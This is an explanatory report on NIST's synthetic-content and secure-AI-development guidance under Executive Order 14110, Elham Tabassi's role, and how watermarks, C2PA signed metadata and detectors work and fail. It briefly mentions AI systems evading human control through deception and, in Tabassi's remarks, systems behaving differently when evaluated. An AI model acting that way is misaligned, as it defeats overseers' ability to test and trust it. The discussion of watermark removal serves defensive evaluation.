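# Elham Tabassi and NIST's guidance on synthetic content and secure AI development under Executive Order 14110

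## The executive order, NIST's assignments and Elham Tabassi's role

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods, test procedures and technical guidance. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), which gave federal agencies many tasks related to artificial intelligence. Several of NIST's tasks were to write guidance. Two of the resulting documents are NIST AI 100-4, a survey of ways to mark, detect and label AI-generated content, and NIST SP 800-218A, which adapts established secure software practices to developing AI models. Elham Tabassi, an electrical engineer, was NIST's chief AI advisor in 2024, when the agency published both. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, two months after the final version of AI 100-4 appeared.

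NIST cannot make companies follow its advice. In a January 2024 interview with AP about the order, Tabassi said NIST was a non-regulatory agency and would not decide which companies' models had to undergo government testing. She counted "more than a dozen people" on its AI team, and AP put the agency's budget at $1.6 billion. NIST's guidance becomes binding only when another body writes it into a regulation, contract or law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), began this process for critical infrastructure by directing officials to take steps towards mandating guidelines that drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. It also directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. It did not require private developers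 to follow AI 100-4 or SP 800-218A.

### What the order asked for

Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days (until 26 July 2024) to establish guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This work included writing a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's list of practices for building software with fewer vulnerabilities. The companion had to add practices for generative AI and for dual-use foundation models.

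The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such a capability qualifies even if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model or modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

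Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, in steps whose deadlines each ran from the step before. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to send a report to the President's national security adviser and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to federal agencies. The report had to identify existing methods, and possible new ones, for six purposes:

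- authenticating content and tracking its provenance;
- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks;
- detecting synthetic content;
- preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people;
- testing the software for these purposes;
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

Commerce then had 180 days to develop guidance on the existing tools and practices. After that, OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish, and the council that writes federal procurement rules had to consider amending those rules to match.

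The order defines synthetic content as information, such as images, video, audio and text, that algorithms (including AI) have generated or significantly modified. This definition is broad enough to include a heavily filtered photograph. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the final version of AI 100-4, repeats the definition but concentrates on AI output and AI edits that meaningfully affect how people interpret what they see or hear. Provenance means the recorded origin and history of a piece of content, a dataset or a model.

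A detector's true positive rate is the share of synthetic items that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags. Interpreting these rates also requires some idea of how common synthetic items are in the material. For example, if a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% is run on 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are synthetic, it will flag 900 synthetic images and 1,980 authentic ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

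### From drafts to final versions

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs EO 14110 |
| 21 December 2023 | NIST publishes a request for information on its assignments |
| 17 January 2024 | NIST holds a virtual workshop on secure development of AI models |
| 29 April 2024 | NIST releases drafts of AI 100-4, SP 800-218A and two other documents |
| 2 June 2024 | The comment period closes |
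| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes the final SP 800-218A |
| 20 November 2024 | NIST publishes the final AI 100-4 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds EO 14110 |

In its notice asking for comments, NIST (2024) said that responses to the December request had informed the draft of AI 100-4, while the January workshop had informed the draft of SP 800-218A. NIST had already begun work on synthetic content in June 2023, when it set up a public working group whose topics included authenticating such material. When AP reminded Tabassi that she had called the July deadline "almost impossible", she agreed, but added that the agency was not starting from scratch. SP 800-218A came out on the day of the deadline, and AI 100-4 followed almost four months later.

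It is hard to tell how much of section 4.5 the government completed, because NIST's publications do not clearly separate the report from the guidance. NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023), a web page that the agency updated when the draft of AI 100-4 came out, describes the draft as material that would inform the Secretary's report to OMB. The final version also lists its topics in almost the exact words of section 4.5(a), the clause on the report. Yet NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's summary of its work under the order, calls the same publication its "first synthetic content guidance report". AI 100-4 probably began as a public counterpart to the report and ended up as the guidance too. If Commerce sent its report to OMB on time, the guidance was due by 23 December 2024, and NIST had published AI 100-4 by then.

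The 180-day deadline for OMB's labelling rules, counted from 20 November 2024, fell on 19 May 2025, four months after the order was rescinded. NIST's summary mentions no such rules, but it covers only NIST's own releases, so OMB could have acted early without it being listed there. From 20 January 2025 the order no longer obliged OMB to write the rules or the procurement council to consider them. Those steps would have turned a survey of techniques into instructions for federal agencies.

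Another of the April drafts, AI 100-5, is a plan for American participation in international AI standards, and NIST's catalogue does list Tabassi as an author of this one. NIST published the final version, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024), on 26 July 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guidance on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, the plan recommends taking part in standards work, bringing in a wide range of participants and promoting alignment between countries, for both cross-industry and sector-specific standards. NIST reissued the plan under the same title in April 2025, after the rescission, with what it called minor editorial updates. The catalogue entry for that version (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) records 57 comments on the draft and no longer lists Tabassi, who had left the agency by then.

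### Tabassi's posts and her part in the documents

Tabassi joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist, according to *Elham Tabassi*, her profile at Brookings, the Washington think tank where she now works. Her early research was in biometrics, and she invented a method for scoring the quality of fingerprint images that became a global standard. She then moved into management. In *Trustworthy AI* (2022), her testimony to a House subcommittee on 29 September, Tabassi gave her post as chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. She was the laboratory's associate director for emerging technologies by 18 October 2023, when she gave the testimony *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, twelve days before Biden signed the order. In both years she also led NIST's programme on trustworthy and responsible AI, whose best-known product is the AI Risk Management Framework. She was the framework's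 lead author.

By January 2024, AP was calling her NIST's chief AI advisor. She also held a post at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST to test advanced AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute's leadership on 7 February 2024. On 7 May, in *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi*, a podcast recorded before an audience in Washington, Haddad (2024) introduced Tabassi as both chief AI advisor and the institute's chief technology officer. Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative from 10 March.

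Tabassi's documented part in the two publications is small. The acknowledgments in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4; Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) list her among ten people thanked for comments and contributions, and NIST's April 2024 draft also acknowledged her. She is not one of the six authors listed in NIST's catalogue. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) also has six authors, and she is not among them. Five came from NIST's security staff and a contractor, and one came from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

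Tabassi held senior posts in the organizations that produced the work. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* names the institute as the publisher of AI 100-4, and she spoke for NIST about all four drafts. She was therefore a senior official and public representative of the effort, but this doesn't show that she wrote or decided any particular passage.

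### What she said in public

Tabassi's fullest remarks on synthetic content come from her May 2024 conversation with Haddad, a week after the drafts appeared. She described AI 100-4 as a landscape survey that starts with terminology, because people in the field often use one word for different things. She said that recording where content came from would not solve the problem of transparency on its own, and that a known origin does not make content trustworthy. An audience member asked what NIST could do about Russian AI-made images in the coming presidential election. She replied that misinformation was "several steps away" from NIST's work, and that the agency was not yet developing guidelines on synthetic content, only establishing what people knew. Haddad asked whether an ordinary person would ever be able to tell synthetic content from original. She thought so, provided that researchers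 also worked out how to present the information to people.

She also promoted NIST's GenAI challenge, a contest in which some entrants submit programs that generate text and others submit programs that try to tell machine text from human text. NIST planned to run each side's best entries against the other's so that both would improve.

Her argument for voluntary standards was practical. She told Haddad that laws require AI to be "safe" or "non-discriminatory" without defining the words or explaining how to test for them. If standards bodies don't supply the tests, courts will end up settling the question case by case, which she wanted to avoid. This gives regulators a reason to want standards, and it suits an agency that issues no rules of its own. By the summer of 2026 she was writing about a body with more power. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy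 (2026) discussed a proposal for an industry-funded organisation, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to test frontier models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. They accepted that such a body could be reasonable if no AI company's money paid for the definition of "safe" and early evaluations were given only provisional confidence.

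Since leaving government, Tabassi has spoken most about measurement, and more warily than in 2024. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, a podcast of 18 August 2026 with Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), she compared AI with medicines. The US drug regulator could rely on a largely settled method, the randomised trial, but an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time", on a technology that changes faster than anyone can develop ways to measure it. She also worried that when a tester announces that a model has passed, the public takes this to mean the model is safe, and that once a benchmark decides who may release a product, developers start training towards it, because optimising to pass is much easier than making a model safe. She was discussing frontier-model tests, but both worries apply as much to a detector's published accuracy or a vendor's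 statement that it follows SP 800-218A.

In *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?*, Zweifel-Keegan reported that Tabassi discussed AI evaluation at a Brookings event in spring 2026. Tabassi said that most evaluation methods come from the physical world, where the thing being tested stays the same, but that some AI systems behave differently when they are being evaluated.

Tabassi has said comparatively little about secure AI development. In the January 2024 interview, AP suggested to her that developers had sometimes treated cybersecurity as an afterthought. She answered in general terms that nobody can wait until AI systems are in use to repair them, so the work has to start as early as possible. In May 2024 she made the same point using the example of the three-pin electrical plug, which is designed to make the right action easy and the wrong one difficult. She mentioned secure software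 there only as one item in a list of NIST's tasks. At the 2026 Brookings event she warned that when one AI agent's output feeds another, the weakest agent determines the security of the whole chain. She did not discuss the practices in SP 800-218A in any of these remarks, and her 2026 contributions do not cover watermarks or labels.

### The rescission and the renamed institute

The rescission ended the order's instructions but did not withdraw what NIST had already published. NIST's May 2024 notice had cited both the order and a section of the statute that sets out NIST's functions as authority for the drafts, and a president can't rescind a statute. A further order later in January 2025 directed agencies to review what they had done under EO 14110, but the two documents stayed in place. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST's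 web page for SP 800-218A, carries an update dated 25 June 2025 and still recommends the profile to producers and buyers of AI systems. The documents did lose the order's supporting arrangements, including its requirement that Commerce periodically update the synthetic content guidance.

The AI Safety Institute also survived. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, MeriTalk reported, changed its mission statement. Representative Jay Obernolte has announced a bill to give the center a permanent basis in law. The center's work has moved towards testing frontier models. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes agreements of 5 May 2026 under which the center evaluates systems from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

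## Recording where content came from: watermarks and signed metadata

NIST's AI 100-4 explains how each technique works, names example tools without recommending them, and lists open research problems. Some of the techniques check unmarked content for signs of AI generation. The others record content's origin when someone creates or edits it. A watermark is information embedded in the content's pixels, sounds or words. Metadata is descriptive data that accompanies the content, such as the time and place of a photograph, and a digital signature can show whether anyone has changed that data.

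### How the purpose changed after the draft

In the April 2024 draft, NIST listed four ways these techniques could reduce risk, including "asserting ownership of content". The final version lists three and omits ownership. NIST also removed intellectual property and copyright from its list of harms, and cut a table that suggested using robust watermarks to protect intellectual property. The final version still includes ownership details among the information that a watermark or metadata can carry.

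This brought the document closer to the executive order, whose six purposes for the report did not include copyright. Rights holders were following the work, and NIST's list of commenters includes a joint submission from three American music-industry associations.

In the final version, NIST also added a warning that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices", such as the phones on which many people take, edit and view pictures.

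### Choices in watermarking

People can see or hear an overt watermark, such as a logo across a stock photograph, without special software. A covert watermark consists of changes too small for people to notice, which a program called a detector can read. Overt marks are easy to crop or edit out if they cover only a small part of a picture. Covert marks are usually harder to remove, but a detector will sometimes miss one or report one that isn't there.

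A covert watermark can be public or private. Anyone can get the tools to detect a public watermark, so a single website could check for many companies' marks. But attackers can use the same tools to adjust their content until the detector no longer finds the mark, or to learn how to forge it. Only the developer and perhaps some chosen partners can detect a private watermark. This protects the mark but makes everyone else depend on them, and someone checking an image against five companies' generators may need five different services. NIST lists combining the scalability of public watermarks with the security of private ones as an unsolved problem.

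Developers also have to decide whether to add the mark after or during generation. Afterwards, they can alter the finished file, for example by changing the least significant bits of some pixels, which are the digits that affect colour least. Compressing or cropping the image can destroy such a mark. Many image generators are diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into a picture. During generation, a developer can hide a pattern in the starting noise that someone with the model can later recover. This mark survives ordinary edits better because it is spread through the whole picture.

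With either approach, the mark usually comes from software that runs alongside the model, not from the model's weights, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can switch the watermarking off. Even if a developer has trained the model to add the mark, a little more training may stop it from doing so. Watermarking is therefore much more useful for services that a company hosts than for models whose weights anyone can download.

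Designers also face a trade-off between capacity (how much information the mark carries), robustness (how well it survives changes) and distortion (how much it harms the content). Suppose an image has 1,000 places where a small change would go unnoticed. A 10-bit code, enough to distinguish about a thousand AI models, could be repeated 100 times, and a detector could probably still read it after an edit had ruined half of the copies. A 100-bit code, enough to give every image its own number, could be repeated only ten times and would tolerate less damage. Making more or larger changes would increase both capacity and robustness, but at some point people would notice them. Some ways of representing an image ease the trade-off by making a mark naturally resistant to particular edits, such as rotation.

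### A text watermark, worked through

Text is harder to watermark than images because it has far less room for hidden changes and people can easily reword it. Most text watermarks therefore carry no information beyond their presence.

One example in NIST's survey is the red/green watermark. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one according to a set of probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking software feeds the preceding text into a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a seemingly random number. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and then makes the model favour the green one. The lists keep changing, so a reader sees nothing odd. A detector that knows the function can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. It then calculates a score:

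z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share that would be green without a watermark. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how large a surplus or shortfall chance alone tends to produce. These are some examples with γ = 0.5:

| Text | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (G) | z | Chance of at least this many green tokens without a watermark |
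|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Paraphrased output | 200 | 110 | 1.4 | about 1 in 11 |
| Longer paraphrased output | 800 | 440 | 2.8 | about 1 in 400 |

Both paraphrased texts are 55% green, but the longer one gives much stronger evidence. The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T while the standard deviation grows with its square root, so a text four times as long has twice the score. Whether a score of 2.8 is enough depends on how many false alarms the detector's operator will accept. About one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach a score of 4 by chance. To reach that threshold, a text that is 70% green needs 100 tokens, and one that is 55% green needs 1,600.

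The method also needs more than one sensible option for the next token. After a prompt ending in "1 + 1 =", the only sensible next token is "2", whichever list it is on.

### Removal and forgery

The experiments that NIST cites fit this arithmetic. When researchers had another model repeatedly paraphrase texts of about 225 words, the detection rate fell as low as 20%. In tests closer to ordinary use, paraphrasing reduced detection considerably in short texts but only a little in texts longer than about 400 words. The two results come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. An attacker who has learned which tokens a watermark favours can remove it from longer texts too.

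Researchers have also removed many kinds of image watermark, in some cases without knowing how the scheme worked. They have proved that removal is always possible for marks that change an image's pixels only slightly. The proof doesn't cover marks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise, but researchers have removed those too, given enough access to the detector or enough marked images. In its draft, NIST described attacks on the more robust watermarks as comparatively difficult. In the final version, it instead said that researchers have consistently found most current schemes vulnerable. It remains unclear how much the effort involved would deter real attackers.

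Forgery means making content appear to carry a watermark it never received. In one experiment, researchers produced text that detectors attributed to another model's watermark 80% of the time. For images, forgery reduced detectors' performance by around 5 to 20%, depending on the watermark. A forged text watermark matters a great deal if it makes one company's model look responsible for abusive material, but little if the only question is whether some AI wrote the text. A small edit can also reverse the meaning of a genuinely watermarked text and leave the watermark intact, so a forger may not need to imitate the watermark at all.

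### A photograph's path through C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes an open specification for signed metadata, which it markets as Content Credentials. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part. Suppose a photojournalist uses a camera that supports it:

1. The camera writes a manifest, a block of metadata with details such as the device and the time. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would change if the image did, and signs the hash and the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from an outside authority states whose key it is.
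2. A picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. If the editing program supports C2PA, it adds a manifest describing the changes, links it to the camera's manifest and signs the result with its own key.
3. The newspaper uploads the picture to a social media platform, which may keep the manifest and show it to users, or strip it out.
4. A reader opens the picture in a checking tool. The tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

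If everything matches, the reader knows who vouched for the picture and that nobody has changed the signed parts since, but not whether the metadata is true. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a screen. NIST compares a signature to notarisation, and C2PA (2025) states that Content Credentials do not judge whether provenance data is "true". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) likewise describes a valid signature as proof of which key signed the metadata, not of what the metadata asserts.

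Signed metadata is most commonly lost at upload, where platforms often strip it, sometimes to protect users' privacy. LinkedIn and TikTok have adopted Content Credentials, but according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, stripping remains common as images move around the internet. A watermark can help if it contains an identifying number, which a checking tool can use to find a stored copy of the manifest.

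Keys are another weak point. Cameras often work offline, so their makers have to store private keys in the camera, where thieves may be able to reach them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image without stealing its key. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional because of privacy concerns.

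Anyone can also issue themselves a certificate under any name. The resulting signature is mathematically valid, so the reader's only protection is a clear warning that the issuer is not on the trusted list. By contrast, a freelance photographer who wants to sign legitimately under their own name must obtain a certificate from a trusted issuer, perhaps pay for it, and keep a key safe.

Finally, a record of who took a picture, when and where can put that person in danger. C2PA recommends that tools add metadata only with the user's consent, but it cannot make careless or malicious toolmakers comply. Protecting privacy can also weaken security. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves location data outside the signed part of the file, which allows someone to remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the location with a false one, and a C2PA-approved checking tool displayed it without a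 warning. They also found that someone could replace a picture's trusted timestamp undetected. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file had not changed.

They concluded that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification fulfil neither of C2PA's two security claims, and advised against relying on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Krawetz works at Hacker Factor, which publishes a rival signing format, and three of the study's five goals go beyond what C2PA promises. Even so, the failures involve named products, and other researchers can check them. In 2024 NIST noted that C2PA had carried out its own main evaluation, and suggested further analysis and adversarial testing. This study does some of that work, and its results are bad enough that a C2PA check alone should not settle an important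 question.

### Comments on the draft and the final text

Several changes to these parts of AI 100-4 match commenters' requests. The closest match is the wording of a passage on privacy. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warned that sharing metadata between systems would create "multiple windows for legitimate or illegitimate access, sharing and exposure", and the final version refers to "many windows for legitimate and illegitimate access, sharing, and exposure". NIST very likely adapted the forum's sentence. The forum also complained that the draft ignored biometric data, such as face prints, that might end up in metadata. The final version's section on metadata and privacy still does not mention such data.

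The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) pointed out that watermarks, like metadata, can reveal personal information, and asked how provenance records would fit with a person's right to control or delete data about them. The final version has a new passage on privacy in watermarking, and another on the value of letting people control or delete their metadata. These passages cover the same subjects as the comment but don't share its wording, so the comment may have prompted them, or NIST may have got the ideas from other commenters or its own staff.

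Verance (2024), which sells watermarking technology, asked NIST to give equal attention to marking authentic media, recognize that watermarks can point to metadata stored elsewhere, and acknowledge that forgery is more dangerous than removal. NIST had already noted in the draft that the techniques work on authentic content, and the final version gives a camera as an example. The final version also describes watermarks that carry a lookup number and discusses forgery separately, but it does not rank forgery above removal. In ranking forgery higher, Verance assumes that nearly all trustworthy content carries a mark, so that an unmarked item looks suspicious. As long as most authentic content is unmarked, removal is also a serious threat, because a fake stripped of its mark blends in.

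M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, was more critical in its *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, calling most of the techniques "stop-gap measures". It suggested protecting content and metadata with the same cryptographic mechanism in the meantime, and the final version describes a single signature that covers both. C2PA, Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc also submitted comments, and all three had a direct interest in how NIST presented these techniques.

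### Adoption and robustness since 2024

Signed metadata has spread faster than NIST's warning about mobile devices might suggest. In January 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), listed the Pixel 10 and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon as products with C2PA built in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) reported that the C2PA specification was on a fast track to become an international standard, ISO 22144, but it had not become one by April 2026. The US Department of Defense's guidance on Content Credentials refers readers to NIST's AI 100-4 for a fuller overview of provenance techniques.

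In AI 100-4, NIST had suggested using a robust watermark and signed metadata together. Young and colleagues examined such combinations for images, audio and video, and recommended that AI companies sign the manifest in a secure online environment and embed a covert watermark that leads back to it. They also recommended that checking tools show the public only results based on a valid manifest, whether it came with the file or was found through the watermark. They found a third method, matching content against a database of approximate fingerprints, too unreliable for this purpose, though useful to investigators.

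Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has reason to speak well of it, so the limitations reported in the study are more persuasive. An ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results unless its maker adds secure hardware, and the researchers expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three methods. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. These findings support NIST's pessimism about robustness, as do recent experiments that achieved near-perfect removal of covert watermarks with little loss of quality. Visible watermarks are also vulnerable, since even novices can remove them.

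### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a briefing from Luxembourg's industry federation, synthetic text, images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks that make them detectable as AI output. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Usercentrics, a compliance software company. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI to December 2027, but according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

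The European duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, given the state of the art and the type of content. This limit matters most for text, where watermarks are weakest. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AI Transparency Act is more detailed. Young and colleagues described its timetable in January 2026, while the amendment process was still under way:

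| Date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content, offer users a visible one and provide a free-to-access checking tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
| January 2027 | Sites that host AI models | Stop knowingly offering generators that do not add the required disclosures |
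| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users include provenance data in what they record |

The law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that no current method meets that description. They also worry that, to meet their duty, platforms might display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can alter, alongside signed manifests. China and South Korea also have labelling laws in force.

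The United States has no equivalent federal duty for AI companies. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill, would direct NIST to develop standards for watermarking and provenance information, which would give this work a firmer legal basis than the rescinded order did. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

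## Detecting and labelling synthetic content, and preventing abusive imagery

Laws that require marking can't cover every generator, and marks are often lost when files are shared, so people have to judge whether many unmarked items are synthetic. In AI 100-4, NIST describes three ways to do this: looking for provenance data, analysing the content with software, and asking people to assess it. It suggests combining methods where a mistake would be serious, such as in election security or abuse investigations.

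Looking for provenance data is the easiest of these methods, but finding none proves little as long as most authentic content is unmarked. A missing signature would mean more if the picture supposedly came from a news agency that signed all its photographs. An AI company could also keep a copy of everything its models generate and compare suspicious items with the archive. NIST mentions this idea but notes that researchers have not yet studied it much.

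Using people to detect synthetic content is expensive and unreliable. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly classified between 61% and 100% of answers as human- or AI-written, depending on the language and subject. In another 2023 study, people judging text did no better than chance, and in a 2024 study, people judging audio, images and video performed near chance. NIST expects the task to become harder as generators improve.

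Many items are also only partly synthetic. If someone uses AI to remove a passer-by from a holiday photograph, most of the picture is still real, and people have to judge whether the change matters because no detector can determine that.

### What automated detectors examine

Some detectors look for mistakes that a careful person could also notice, such as shadows that don't fit the light, mismatched earrings, or statements that contradict each other. Others look for signs of a real recording, such as breaths and pauses in speech.

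Software can also measure things that people can't see or hear. Camera sensors have tiny flaws that leave a faint pattern of noise in every photograph, while image generators leave patterns of their own. Differences in compression between parts of a picture may show that someone has inserted something. A common measure for text is perplexity, which is how unpredictable the words are to a language model. AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, but an elaborate or unusual prompt can make it less so.

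A detector turns such measurements into a score, using either a fixed formula or a model trained on labelled examples. A trained model can pick up clues that nobody specified, but those clues may be peculiar to the generators in its training data. NIST therefore recommends testing detectors on content from generators not represented in that data. The test material should also match the intended use in language, accent, length and compression.

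### Accuracy figures from 2022 to 2024

The operator of a detector chooses a cut-off score above which an item counts as synthetic. Accuracy is the share of items that the detector then classifies correctly. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 50% is no better than guessing. NIST collected these results:

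| Material | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Images from unfamiliar generators | Accuracy 50–62%, AUC 52–91% | 2022 paper |
| Images from unfamiliar generators | Accuracy 61–70% | 2023 paper |
| Video | Accuracy 62–99%, AUC 82–98% | 2023 survey |
| Audio | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90% | As of September 2024 |
| Texts of about 750 words | AUC about 90% | Cited in November 2024 |

Detectors did little better than chance on short texts, but on longer ones the best detectors kept an AUC of about 80% or more even after paraphrasing. Most text detectors were built for English, and they more often wrongly flagged writing by people whose first language was not English.

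The 2022 image results suggest one reason why detectors do badly on new generators. An AUC as high as 91% with an accuracy of no more than 62% can occur when a detector ranks items fairly well but its cut-off, which suited older generators, is wrong for a new one. Moving the cut-off would help, but the operator would need examples from the new generator to know where to set it.

These figures come from testing detectors on generators that newer models have since replaced, so they do not show how well anyone can detect the output of late-2026 models. A buyer should ask a vendor which generators it tested, when it tested them, and whether it compressed and resized the files as a social media platform would.

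### Is 80% enough?

According to NIST, some experts argue that accuracy and AUC hide the most damaging error, which is labelling a person's own work as synthetic. Some studies instead fix the false positive rate at a low level, such as 1% or 0.01%, and report the detector's true positive rate at that level.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose that the scores of authentic and synthetic items follow bell curves of equal width. AUC would then correspond to these true positive rates:

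| AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 83% |

Real scores need not follow this pattern, but the table shows that a detector with an AUC of 90% can still miss most synthetic items if the operator allows only one false alarm per hundred authentic ones.

NIST asks whether a true positive rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 1% is good enough, and replies that it depends on the use. It also depends on how common synthetic items are. These are the results for 10,000 items:

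| Synthetic items | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 50 | 40 | about 100 | 29% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because the detector classifies 98.9% of the items in the second row correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more synthetic items. On the same bell-curve assumption, lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about one false alarm in the second row, and the detector would find only about 15 of the 50 synthetic items.

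Teachers have wrongly accused students of cheating because of text detectors. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 20 honest essays has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The teacher can't resolve the matter by rereading the essay, since people are often no better than chance at recognizing synthetic text. The teacher needs separate evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the work. A detector with these error rates could reasonably help a moderator decide what to examine first, but it shouldn't be the basis for punishing anyone.

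An average error rate can also hide an unfairly high rate for one group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 honest essays come from native speakers of English, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 100 come from other students, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is still 1%. In early 2024, before the draft appeared, Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute asked NIST to have tests report results separately for different groups. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, warned in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) that audio detectors designed around English could misidentify other people's speech as synthetic, and that using detectors across many platforms could multiply such errors.

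In the final version, NIST notes that mainstream tests seldom cover fairness or privacy and says that adding them could help, but it does not ask testers to publish separate results for each group. A school or platform that buys a detector should still request these results.

### Labels and trust

Most provenance data can be read only by machines, which makes it an indirect disclosure. A direct disclosure is one that people can see or hear, such as an icon on a picture, a spoken notice before a video or a warning beside a social media post.

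The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations, asked NIST to use these two terms consistently, arguing that they would remind technical readers that an audience eventually has to understand the result. NIST's April draft opened its survey of techniques with the distinction. The final version is organised around provenance and detection instead, and explains the terms only when it reaches labels. But NIST also added a section on labels and how people perceive them, which partly meets the partnership's concern by stating that a readable label is often the purpose of the machine-readable data. That section does not include the comparison the partnership requested between labels and other kinds of context, such as notes written by users.

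A label's wording depends on its purpose. A process-based label describes how someone made the content ("AI-generated"), while an impact-based label warns of possible harm ("deceptive"). The BBC, for example, used AI to swap interviewees' faces to keep them anonymous, and told viewers so in captions and narration. Those faces could fairly be labelled "AI-generated" but not "deceptive". A real photograph with a false caption may deserve a warning even though no AI was involved. NIST cautions that labels will probably fail if people take "synthetic" to mean harmful and "authentic" to mean harmless.

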